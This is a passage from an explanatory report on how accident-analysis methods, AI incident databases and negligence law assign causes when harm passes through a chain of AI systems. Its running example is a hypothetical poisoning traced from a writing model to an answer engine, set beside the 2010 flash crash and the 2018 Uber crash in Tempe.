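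The mushroom case meets only the first condition. B's article might be online for weeks before the reader asks about it, which leaves plenty of time to correct it if anyone is checking. Perrow also distinguished unforeseen combinations of failures from a single fault that spreads along a foreseeable path. After Ray's experiments with invented Google updates, companies can foresee that a false page may reach an answer engine, so calling the poisoning a normal accident would excuse them too easily.

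Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, looked for causes further from the scene. His AcciMap (1997) is a chart with government at the top, then regulators, companies, managers and staff, and the physical events at the bottom. Lines connect each decision to what it made possible. Rasmussen thought competition pushes firms toward the edge of safe practice, and that each firm cuts costs without knowing how much safety margin the others have used up. B saved money by not using an editor and D by not checking for copies, and each would have been safer if the other had spent the money. An AcciMap would also include the advertising companies that pay B for each visitor and the people who design tests that reward models for guessing, though neither group worked on the article.

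### Leveson's control model applied to each link

The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). An investigator using it starts with the safety constraints, which are the conditions that must hold if nobody is to get hurt, and then identifies the controllers, which are the people, organizations or programs that could enforce those constraints. Lawmakers and regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations, and operators constrain the machinery. Each level sends instructions to the level below and receives feedback from it.

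A controller needs the power to act, feedback, and a reasonably accurate picture of what it controls. In STAMP, an accident results when a constraint is missing or unenforced, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late. A cause is therefore a flaw in control, which can exist even when every component works as its designer intended.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the method for using STAMP after an accident. Investigators map the controllers and ask what each one should have enforced, what it knew, and why its decisions seemed reasonable at the time. For the mushroom case, with some plausible assumptions about what the companies could see, the analysis looks like this:

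| Link | Safety constraint | Who could enforce it | Feedback they had | Why control failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's writing model | Do not invent facts about poisons or named people | Company A, through training and testing | Test scores, but no news of this article | The tests rewarded guessing, and no report of the error reached A |
| Content farm B | Have a person check health claims and accusations before publication | B's owner, or the advertising companies that pay B | Visitor numbers and income | A false page earned as much as a true one |
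| Four copying sites | Name the original page and pass on its corrections | Each site's owner, or its advertisers | Visitor numbers and income | The rewriting tools removed signs of the origin, and nobody checked the claims |
| C's index | Do not present copies as separate sources | Company C | The text of all five pages | C's checks looked for spam and matching wording, and the copies had new wording |
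| D's answer engine | Do not call a wild food safe unless independent, reliable sources agree | Company D | The five pages, clicks and user ratings | The engine counted pages without asking where they came from |
| The reader | Do not eat a wild mushroom on the strength of one answer | The reader | A confident answer with agreeing sources | The story about the botanist discredited the warning |

Most of the feedback in the table is about money or popularity. B would have learned within hours that an article had no visitors, but might never have learned that it was false. D could receive a complaint only from someone who had noticed the error, and a reader who trusted the answer would not notice it until after eating the meal.

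The botanist knew that the mushroom was poisonous and that there had been no conviction, so one person could have corrected both claims. But nothing in the chain would have alerted the botanist to either claim before the harm, or required anyone to listen afterward. C and D could have acted but lacked this information. A domino model can't represent this gap, because the botanist's silence didn't trigger any later event.

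With STAMP, we can also describe D's mistake more precisely than by saying "the engine repeated a falsehood". The engine applied its rule correctly, but D built it on the false assumption that two web pages that agree are independent sources.

### When every part works normally

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM, 2012) starts with how a system normally works. Investigators describe the system as a set of functions, such as writing, publishing, copying, indexing and answering, and record how each one's performance varies from day to day. Popchanovska and colleagues explain that this normal variation can combine, or resonate, across functions until the whole system fails, even though no single part has failed. They suggest that the method suits cases where a plausible but wrong output passes through review, publication and decision steps that each work as intended.

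Under FRAM, the cause in the mushroom case is a combination of ordinary variations. The model's accuracy varies with the subject, and it was low for an obscure botanist. The number of sites that copy an article also varies, and four copied this one. D's engine answers some questions from many good sources and others from a few poor ones. If nobody had copied the weak article, it would have failed D's two-page rule.

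This approach suits a chain of separate systems better than STAMP does, because it doesn't require a controller. Its weakness is that it starts from normal performance. B normally published articles unread, and an investigator who records this as everyday variation may not ask whether B should have been allowed to work that way.

### Chains that nobody controls

All these models except perhaps FRAM were developed around organizations in which somebody could give orders. An airline has managers, and a regulator oversees them. STAMP would also fit a team of AI agents that one company runs. In the mushroom case, each company has its own small hierarchy, and the false claims passed between these hierarchies. A can't instruct D, and neither has any power over the copying sites.

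An investigator can still draw the chart and report that a controller is missing at the top, but that finding assumes there should be one. Few people would object to giving somebody the power to stop false advice about poisons, but many would object if that power covered everything published on the web. STAMP can't settle whether such a controller should exist, because it starts from a given set of losses to prevent and includes no way to weigh them against free publication.

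C and D are partial controllers, because all five pages passed through C's index and D's engine, the only places in the chain where anyone could have compared them. An investigator using STAMP would therefore examine C and D as possible places to fix the failure, even though the error began with A.

Researchers have begun applying these methods to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STPA, the version of Leveson's method for finding hazards before an accident, to sort the reasons people might lose control of AI systems. It cites an earlier trial on an AI system in which STPA identified causal factors that less structured methods may miss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that a company that has already done an STPA analysis could start a CAST investigation quickly, because both use the same map of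 controllers. It also lists the 2008 financial crisis among events studied with CAST, so the method isn't confined to single organizations. But for a chain of AI systems run by unrelated companies, no company is likely to have drawn the map in advance.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is more cautious and asks whether STAMP can apply to systems that developers specify by example instead of by written procedure. B's owner could have followed a rule that a person must read every health article, and an inspector could have checked. Company A can't follow the rule "do not invent facts" in the same way. It can only train and test the model until inventions become rare, so somebody has to choose an acceptable rate. The paper also warns that an analysis is valid only within the boundaries the analyst chose, and that a detailed one may persuade people that a system is safe. For example, an STPA study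 of D's engine could look thorough but never mention copying if it treated web pages as an outside input.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes into system factors (such as training and the code around a model), contextual factors (such as misleading web pages) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). The scheme is based on methods that aviation investigators use for human error. It works well for one agent at a time, but in a chain, the category of a cause depends on which system is being investigated. An investigation of A's model would trace A's invented claim to a system factor, while an investigation of D's engine would treat the same claim as a contextual factor.

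### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, mostly because of automated trading programs belonging to separate firms. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their findings.

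Investors were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of this size had taken more than five hours.

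High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, were probably among the first buyers. They soon sold again, and with too few other buyers, they began trading contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The selling program based its sales on trading volume, so for every 1,000 contracts these firms traded among themselves, it tried to sell about 90 more, although no new buyer had appeared.

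D's engine makes the same kind of mistake when it counts copied pages. In both cases, a program relies on a number that normally indicates demand for contracts or independent support for a claim, and other programs raise that number without adding any demand or support. The regulators concluded that high trading volume is not a reliable sign of a market's ability to absorb sales.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety mechanism halted E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. But many firms' programs had paused to protect the firms when prices fell, and some firms then withdrew from the stock market. The pauses and withdrawals helped leave so few firms trading that some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later canceled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

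*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined the E-mini records of every trading account for that day and the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Together with the slower market makers, they never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. This fits the regulators' account, but it means the traders helped prices fall by doing what they did every day, which is the sort of failure FRAM describes.

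The agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the regulators based theirs partly on a first version of the same paper. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, is a more independent check. According to the brokerage blog Themis Trading, they used data from a market-data firm and from the seller. They found suggestive evidence of another contributor, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets close together. In an earlier version of the paper, they described the crash as "the product of agent interaction".

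MarketWatch blamed an algorithm for the 2010 flash crash in a headline. On the same day, a CFTC commissioner wrote that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*). The regulators' explanation did not include Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader whom US prosecutors later charged with 22 counts, including placing bogus orders on the day of the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he received a year of home detention and that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

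These firms didn't know one another, but unlike the companies in the mushroom case, they traded on exchanges that could identify them and stop them all at once. The investigation was still hard. In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, SEC official Berman (2010) recalls that the CFTC gathered its E-mini data in a few weeks because those contracts trade in one market. The SEC needed three months for share data because each exchange kept records in its own format. Teams of 20 or more people also interviewed the traders, many of whom had stopped trading because they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Before the interviews, Berman's colleagues had suspected that trading halts and routing problems between exchanges would explain much of the crash, but the traders mostly told them otherwise.

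### The death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber's design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the human operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking down.

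Phone records showed Vasquez was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was only playing in the background and she was looking at Uber's messaging app for employees, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

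Several earlier decisions had left Vasquez as the last safeguard. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the camera recordings that could show whether operators were watching the road. One board member noted that Vasquez had made the same trip 73 times without trouble, and people who watch a reliable machine for long enough tend to stop paying attention.

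The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause". It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their inattention. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB's chairman described the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

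The report's own evidence makes the ranking hard to defend. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation, so Uber should have expected it from any operator. The human factors website Visual Expert makes this criticism and calls the split between probable cause and contributing factors surprising. The split also has little basis under the but-for test, because Herzberg might well have lived if the car had braked in time or a second operator had been watching the road.

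Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. Uber, which prosecutors declined to charge, had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

### Do these models let everyone off?

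Critics fear that such models spread blame so widely that no one is held responsible. If A's tests, B's business, the advertising market and the reader's trust all contributed to the poisoning, each company can defend itself by pointing to the other causes.

Safety researchers usually treat explaining an accident and punishing someone for it as separate tasks. *AUDITA* (2026) describes CAST as a deliberately blame-free method for finding out why and how an accident happened rather than who was responsible. US law also separates the two tasks for transport accidents. The NTSB does not assign fault, and nobody may use any part of its accident reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. The practical reason is that people who expect punishment have a motive to hide what happened. Popchanovska and colleagues make a related point about companies that respond to AI failures with denial. In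 STAMP's terms, denial blocks the feedback that regulators and the public need, which can prolong the harm.

The Tempe case gives the objection little support. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, so the report's long list of contributors can't have protected the company. They charged Vasquez ten months after the report. Blame settled on the person closest to the collision instead of spreading among many parties. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, warns that people who search for a root cause usually settle on operator error or a technical fault and ignore management, and then the same accident happens again.

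A good systems analysis can make it easier to hold companies to account, because it identifies what each of them could have done. "B had nobody check its health articles" is a more useful starting point for a court than "the AI made a mistake". The objection is stronger on how much each company contributed. STAMP doesn't weight the rows of its table, so a small omission by a copying site can look as important as D's decision to count copies as confirmation.

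*AUDITA* proposes a system for recording what groups of AI agents do. Investigators could use one certified record both to learn from an accident and to establish who contributed how much. This would save effort and prevent two investigations from working with different facts. But a company that expects its logs to be used in court has a reason to keep fewer of them, so the proposal probably depends on a rule that forces companies to keep logs.

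### Where does an investigator stop?

Every cause has earlier causes, and an investigator has to stop somewhere. Rasmussen observed that the stopping point depends on the investigator's purpose. Someone who wants an explanation goes back until they reach a familiar kind of event. Someone who wants to assign responsibility stops at a person who made an error while in control of their own actions, and someone who wants to improve the system stops at the first thing they know how to fix. Sometimes an investigator can go no further because there are no more records. Rasmussen also noticed that tracing causes back through a human decision is difficult, which helps explain why so many investigations end with an operator.

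The NTSB traced the Tempe crash from Vasquez to Uber to the state of Arizona, and it also criticized the federal highway safety agency. It noted that a brick pattern on the median beside the crash site looked like a footpath, and that the city replaced it with rocks after the crash, but it did not list the pattern as a contributing factor. Signs there told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The flash crash investigators described the European debt news first, but as background, and began their explanation of the collapse with the mutual fund's sale.

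In the mushroom case, an engineer at Company D would reasonably stop at the engine's failure to recognize copies, since D can change that. A prosecutor would look for a person and probably stop at B's owner. A researcher who wanted safer models would continue to how Company A tested its model. All three can be right about the facts and still write reports that seem to contradict each other, unless they each explain their purpose and why they stopped where they did.

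The last of the three also depends on evidence that may not exist. If neither A nor B kept a record of the request that produced the article, an outsider could trace the false claims only as far back as B's page. It would be a mistake to treat that page as the origin of the error because it is the first known source.

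## How do AI incident databases record a chain of systems?

Few AI failures get an investigation like the one in Tempe. For most, the public record is an entry in an incident database, which editors or software compile from news reports, court filings and company statements. Researchers and governments count these entries to learn which systems do harm and how. If an entry names only the last system in a chain, the earlier ones are not counted.

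### "Implicated"

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive maintained by a small nonprofit. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". A system is implicated if it played "an important role in the chain of events", even if it was not the main cause. Editors check this with a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened "in substantially the same way" without the system.

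A's writing model and D's answer engine both pass this test. Each copying site's rewriting tool fails it individually, because no single copy was decisive. But editors may also tag a whole class of systems, and "rewriting tools" passes as a class because the four copies were decisive together.

An entry has separate fields for developers, deployers, harmed parties and implicated systems, and each field can hold several names. A full entry for the mushroom case could list A and D as developers, B and D as deployers, and C's index as an implicated system, since that field accepts infrastructure. None of these fields shows who passed what to whom. An editor can explain that only in the description, which is usually about 500 characters long.

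The real entry would probably be much shorter. A newspaper reporter covering the poisoning would name D's engine and perhaps the five pages, but would be unlikely to know which model wrote the first page. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess a developer from writing style or a model's popularity. This rule protects companies from false accusations, but it would also leave A out of the entry, even though the definition covers A's model.

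### "Directly linked"

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has a stricter scheme that its annotators have applied to part of the AIID. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements: an entity, a harm that it suffered or could have suffered, an AI system, and a connection between them. The harm must be "directly linked to a consequence of the behavior" of the system.

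Hoffmann and Frase explain that "directly" does not require the system to be the only cause. It is enough that the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently, and that a clear chain of events connects the system to the harm. This is the but-for test again, so A's model qualifies if someone can trace the chain, even though the model is several steps away from the reader.

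In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check, so the accident does not count as an AI harm. The crash of Uber's self-driving car in Tempe does count, because the car's model had trouble recognizing a jaywalker as a pedestrian. That seems right, but recording Tempe only as an AI harm leaves out the operator's inattention and Uber's decisions about braking and staffing.

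The instructions for annotators are slightly looser than the framework. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, annotators answer "yes" if the harm "may not have occurred" had the technology acted differently. Outsiders don't know how a real answer engine weighs pages, so the harm may have depended on any one rewriting tool. Annotators could therefore answer "yes" for that tool under the instructions, but under the framework's "would" they could do so only if someone showed that the harm depended on it.

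Annotators also answer the question "Was the AI interacting with another AI?" According to the instructions, this happens very rarely, and the examples given are two chatbots in conversation and two self-driving cars in a crash. An annotator could reasonably answer "no" for A's model and D's engine, because they never exchanged a message. The chain would then not be recorded under the only question about multiple AI systems.

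*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a later CSET study, offers a better starting point because it sorts the ways AI leads to harm into six mechanisms and allows for several operating at once. In the mushroom case, A's invented claim is an AI failure, and B's unread article is arguably a failure of human oversight. D's engine fits "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is deployed. Hoffmann's examples include search engines whose ordinary ranking promoted false claims about vaccines. With a separate code for each link, an entry could show that the three companies need different remedies.

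### Technical failures and main causes

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) sets out the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy. Annotators record what a system was for, how it was built, and the "technical failure causes" of the harm, marking each label as "known" or "potential". The first 41 incidents averaged 3.78 failure causes each, and just over half of all labels were "potential".

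This scheme allows for several causes, but only technical ones. It would cover A's invented claim but not B's decision to publish unread text. D's engine is a borderline case because it followed its rule exactly. An annotator would have to decide whether counting copies as confirmation is a technical failure or a bad product decision.

When news reports lack technical detail, annotators look at how others coded earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. This is a sensible way to use scarce expertise, but a wrong guess about one answer engine could influence the codes for the next ten, and the repeated error would look like a real pattern in the incidents. D's engine has the same weakness when it treats copied pages as independent.

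The causal taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of AI risks, has three fields: entity, intent and timing. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines the entity as whichever one "is presented as the main cause of the risk". The choices are "AI", "Human" and "Other", which includes ambiguous cases. The mushroom case would probably be classified as "AI", "Unintentional" and "Post-deployment", which doesn't distinguish A's model from D's engine. Because the entity is whichever one is "presented as" the main cause, the classification also depends heavily on the news report. An article about a careless content farm could lead to "Human", and one about a dangerous chatbot to "AI", although both describe the same poisoning.

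### "Directly or indirectly"

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes two official definitions that are explicitly broader about causation. One, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems "directly or indirectly" causes harm. The harms include injury to health, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

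The EU AI Act counts an incident or malfunction involving an AI system as "serious" if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The table applies all six schemes to the mushroom case, assuming that the botanist lost work because of the engine's answer.

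| Scheme | System named | Does the event count? | One incident or several? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | D's engine, and A's model if a public source identifies it | Yes, for the reader and the botanist | Probably two linked incidents, since the victims and harms differ |
| CSET | Most likely D's engine, taken from the AIID entry | Yes, as harm to health and loss of income | Same as AIID |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Most likely D's engine, taken from the AIID entry | Yes for A's invented claim, doubtful for D's engine | Same as AIID |
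| MIT causal taxonomy | None, only "AI" as the main cause | Yes, since it classifies any AIID entry | Same as AIID |
| OECD | A's model, D's engine and arguably the rewriting tools | Yes for the reader, and for the botanist if the false claim violated a protected right | Possibly one "series of events" |
| EU AI Act | One system at a time | Yes for the reader, and for the botanist only if someone breached fundamental-rights law | Possibly two, one for A's model and one for D's engine |

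The schemes differ mainly because they serve different purposes. The AIID's editors want people to be able to find an event, while the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy is meant to help engineers fix a system. The EU AI Act's definition triggers a company's duty to report, so it concerns a system for which that company is responsible. Both CSET's "directly" and the OECD's "indirectly" can include A's model, so the contrast between them matters less than it seems. They could lead to different results for a single rewriting tool, which contributed to the harm but was not a but-for cause of it.

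They also differ on near misses. If a friend had recognized the mushroom and thrown it away just before the meal, the AIID's rules would class the case as near harm, because someone outside the system prevented the harm. The OECD and EU definitions generally require actual harm, so they would exclude it. If the reader had not believed the answer, the AIID's editors would usually treat the case as an "issue", their term for a hazard that has not yet harmed anyone.

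Even within one database, the totals depend on the definition used. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page shows 82 annotated incidents in the information and communication sector, of which 59 meet CSET's definition of AI harm.

An event can meet the EU definition without anyone having to report it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reporting duties cover providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Company A would have to report only if its model was in one of these groups. A website about wild food and a general answer engine are probably not high-risk systems, so B and D might have no duty to report.

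### The Munich entry

In a 2026 Munich case, a German court held Google liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams, treating the text as Google's own. The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports of AI incidents, has an entry for the case titled *German Court Holds Google Liable for Harmful AI-Generated Content*. The entry names one system, AI Overviews, and says the system's outputs "have directly caused harm".

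The rest of the entry lists the AI principles involved, the industry, the affected stakeholders, the type of harm and the system's task. It has no field for the web pages that the Overview drew on, so a researcher can't tell from it whether Google's system invented the link to scams, misread its sources or repeated what they claimed. Each would need a different correction, and the last would mean that the false claim was still online for other answer engines to find.

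The entry reports a court decision against Google, so it makes sense to name Google's product. But the OECD's definition also allows for several systems and indirect causes, and the entry records only one system and a direct cause. The OECD labels both the entry's summary and its explanation as AI-generated, so software generated the word "directly" from news reports about another AI-generated summary, which was false.

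### How many entries have a causal code?

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the AIID when it held more than 750 incidents. Of these, 214 had CSET codes and 188 had codes for goals, methods and failures, so each scheme covered roughly a quarter of the database.

The MIT codes cover more incidents because a language model assigns them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sent each incident's reports to a version of Claude Sonnet, which summarized the event and classified its cause. The tool used a second request to rate the severity of the harm. The AIID's MIT page shows results for 988 incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page now covers 1,600 using a similar automated process.

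Of the 988 incidents, 699 (71%) have "AI" as the main cause, 281 (28%) have "Human", and 8 (under 1%) have "Other". These figures do not show how often AI systems cause incidents by themselves, because the classifier must choose one main cause for each incident. A chain of three AI systems and two careless companies gets the same code as a single faulty chatbot.

The codes for intent give another reason for caution. The classifier marked 416 incidents as intentional. At least 127 of these must have "AI" as the main cause, even if the rest include every "Human" and "Other" incident. The taxonomy's example of an intentional risk is a system that somebody programmed to deceive, so some of those 127 entries may attribute a person's plan to the machine that carried it out. The 71% share may also be falling, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* shows the share attributed to humans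 rising every year from 2021 to 2025.

### Do annotators agree?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Overview*, citing a forthcoming article, reports that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two human experts agree with each other. A systematic validation study is not yet complete, according to another page of the same project. In Mylius's early spot checks, the classifier's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

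The best evidence on human coders comes from related schemes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, compared coders' answers on a random sample of 150. Before the coders discussed their differences, their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. We would expect this if news reports describe injuries in more detail than they describe software.

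Other studies used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two coders share by the number of different labels they used between them. A score of 1 means identical labels. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers who labeled five security incidents averaged 0.71 with each other, while ChatGPT scored about 0.55 with the human coders. When Popchanovska and colleagues coded how organizations responded to incidents, their two annotators agreed less with each other (0.66) than with a language model (0.76 and 0.81). Agreement with a model may depend on the task and the model, and it doesn't prove that the labels are correct.

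Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced the differences between CSET's annotators but did not remove them. None of these tests required coders to decide which of several connected systems had caused a harm. Coders would probably agree less on that question, because answering it requires facts that news reports seldom contain.

### When does one incident begin and end?

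Sidhu and colleagues list how to record a chain of systems as an open problem, along with how to count one model's harm to many people. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as thousands of separate injuries.

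Counting harms instead of entries can greatly change the results. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, representing two harms, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Three of the 12 described wider problems instead of single cases, and presumably accounted for nearly all of the increase in harms. The count of entries rose sixfold, while the count of harms rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither count measures how much more dangerous chatbots became, since the number of people using them and the amount of press coverage also changed.

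In the mushroom case, the AIID's editors would normally give the entry the date of the harm, even if B had published the article months earlier. The five pages could still be online after D corrected its answer. If a second reader had been poisoned after following D's answer before the correction, the editors could record this as a "variant", a separate incident with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If someone was instead poisoned after following an answer that another company's engine drew from the same pages, this would not be a variant, because the system is different. The editors could link the two entries as "related", but Atherton and McGregor warn against treating such a link as proof of a common cause.

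The AIID's rules therefore group harms by the system involved, usually the last one in the chain. Ten poisonings by ten answer engines could appear as ten loosely related entries, even if all came from B's article. A court deciding on compensation needs a separate record for each victim, while someone trying to remove the false claim needs to see that the ten share a source. A database could serve both by keeping a separate entry for each harm and giving all ten the same identifier for the article.

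### Should a database leave causes to investigators?

The best argument for simple entries is that editors rely on public reports. They can't inspect D's engine or ask A which article its model wrote. A form with twenty questions about causes would produce many guesses, some of them unfair to the companies named, so a short, honest entry is better. Atherton and McGregor make clear that an incident title is not a finding of legal liability or technical causation.

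*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that specialist teams investigate incidents extensively for aviation databases such as the NTSB's, whereas AI incident databases began as community projects. AI incidents often have no equivalent investigators. Ezell and colleagues found that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to report the "chain of events" and analyze root causes, but that the EU had not yet described how to do such an analysis. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities and that no one has a mandate to combine or publish them.

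The argument also conflicts with what the databases already contain. An entry with a code for the "main cause" no longer leaves the cause to investigators, and people will count those codes. The argument works for the AIID's basic entry, which uses the cautious word "implicated", but it doesn't justify a code that allows only one cause. A field for upstream systems would fit the cautious approach better, if editors could leave parts of it unknown.

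### A field for upstream systems

The field has to record connections, each with a sender and a receiver, because even a longer list of systems could not distinguish some cases. The original case had one farm and four copying sites. If five farms had used A's model independently instead, the list could include the same kinds of systems, even though B's article would no longer be decisive.

For each connection, an editor would need to enter:

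- which system, company or person passed something on, and which one received it
- what the claim was at that point, and whether the receiver changed it
- when this happened
- whether the connection is "known" or only "potential", and which document supports it
- whether the receiver had other sources for the claim, and whether those were copies

The last item lets an investigator apply the but-for test to a group of sources as well as to each one. The field also needs to distinguish "nobody has looked" from "someone looked and found no earlier source". Otherwise, researchers could mistake an empty field for evidence that the last system invented the claim.

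An entry for the poisoning might first list a known connection from the five pages to D's engine, supported by the citations in the engine's answer. The connections from B's page to the four copies might be marked "potential", based on dates and similar content. The connection from a writing model to B would list its sender as unknown until A or B released its logs. Even this incomplete entry would show that the five pages may have had one source, which the existing codes would not.

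## Which contributor does the law treat as a cause?

An accident investigator can finish with a list of contributors, but a court has to decide whether each company being sued must pay. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that contracts settle most disputes between companies in an AI supply chain. Negligence law covers people outside those contracts. To win in negligence, a claimant must prove that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm it could have foreseen.

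Proving causation requires showing that a careless act was both a factual and a legal cause of the harm. A factual cause is normally a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. A legal cause is one close enough to the harm for the law to impose liability. Courts sometimes relax the first requirement when a harm has too many contributors, and they use the second to release contributors from liability when their part was too remote.

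### Factual cause and its exceptions

In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, a leading English case on the but-for test from the late 1960s, a night watchman drank tea containing arsenic and went to a hospital. The doctor on duty sent him home without examining him, and he died within hours. The doctor had been careless, but the watchman's widow lost her claim because the right treatment would have come too late to save him.

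A claimant only has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Davison (2026), in *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State*, quotes Lord Phillips's admission that this standard makes some defendants pay for damage they did not cause and lets others who did cause damage avoid liability.

A, B, C and D all pass this test for the reader's poisoning, but no single copying site does, so a claim against the sites needs an exception to the test.

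American judges developed a test for cases involving fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a locomotive may have merged with another fire before it reached the plaintiff's property. Minnesota's highest court accepted that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. The American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarize US common law, used the phrase "substantial factor" in its first Restatement of Torts in 1934 and kept it in the Second in 1965. But the phrase didn't specify how large a factor had to be, and the Third Restatement replaced it with the but-for test and a separate rule for harms with more than one sufficient cause.

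The Third Restatement includes an illustration very close to D's two-page rule. Three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road, and it rolls off. One person's weight would not have moved it, but any two people's would have. The Restatement treats all three people as factual causes, and by the same reasoning each copying site is one too.

English judges ask whether a careless act made a material contribution to the damage. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed a lung disease from silica dust. Some of the dust came from a pneumatic hammer, and the employer could not have prevented it. The rest came from grinders whose dust extractors the employer had allowed to clog. Nobody showed that the worker would have stayed healthy without the grinders' dust, but the employer was still liable because that dust was more than a negligible part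 of what he inhaled.

Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the rule as covering several parties who each breached a duty and contributed to one harm, although no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. That description fits the copying sites if each owed the reader a duty. *Holmes v Poeton*, a 2023 Court of Appeal decision on Parkinson's disease, also supports the reader's claim, because the judges extended the rule to injuries that cannot be divided into parts, and a poisoning that follows from a single answer is such an injury.

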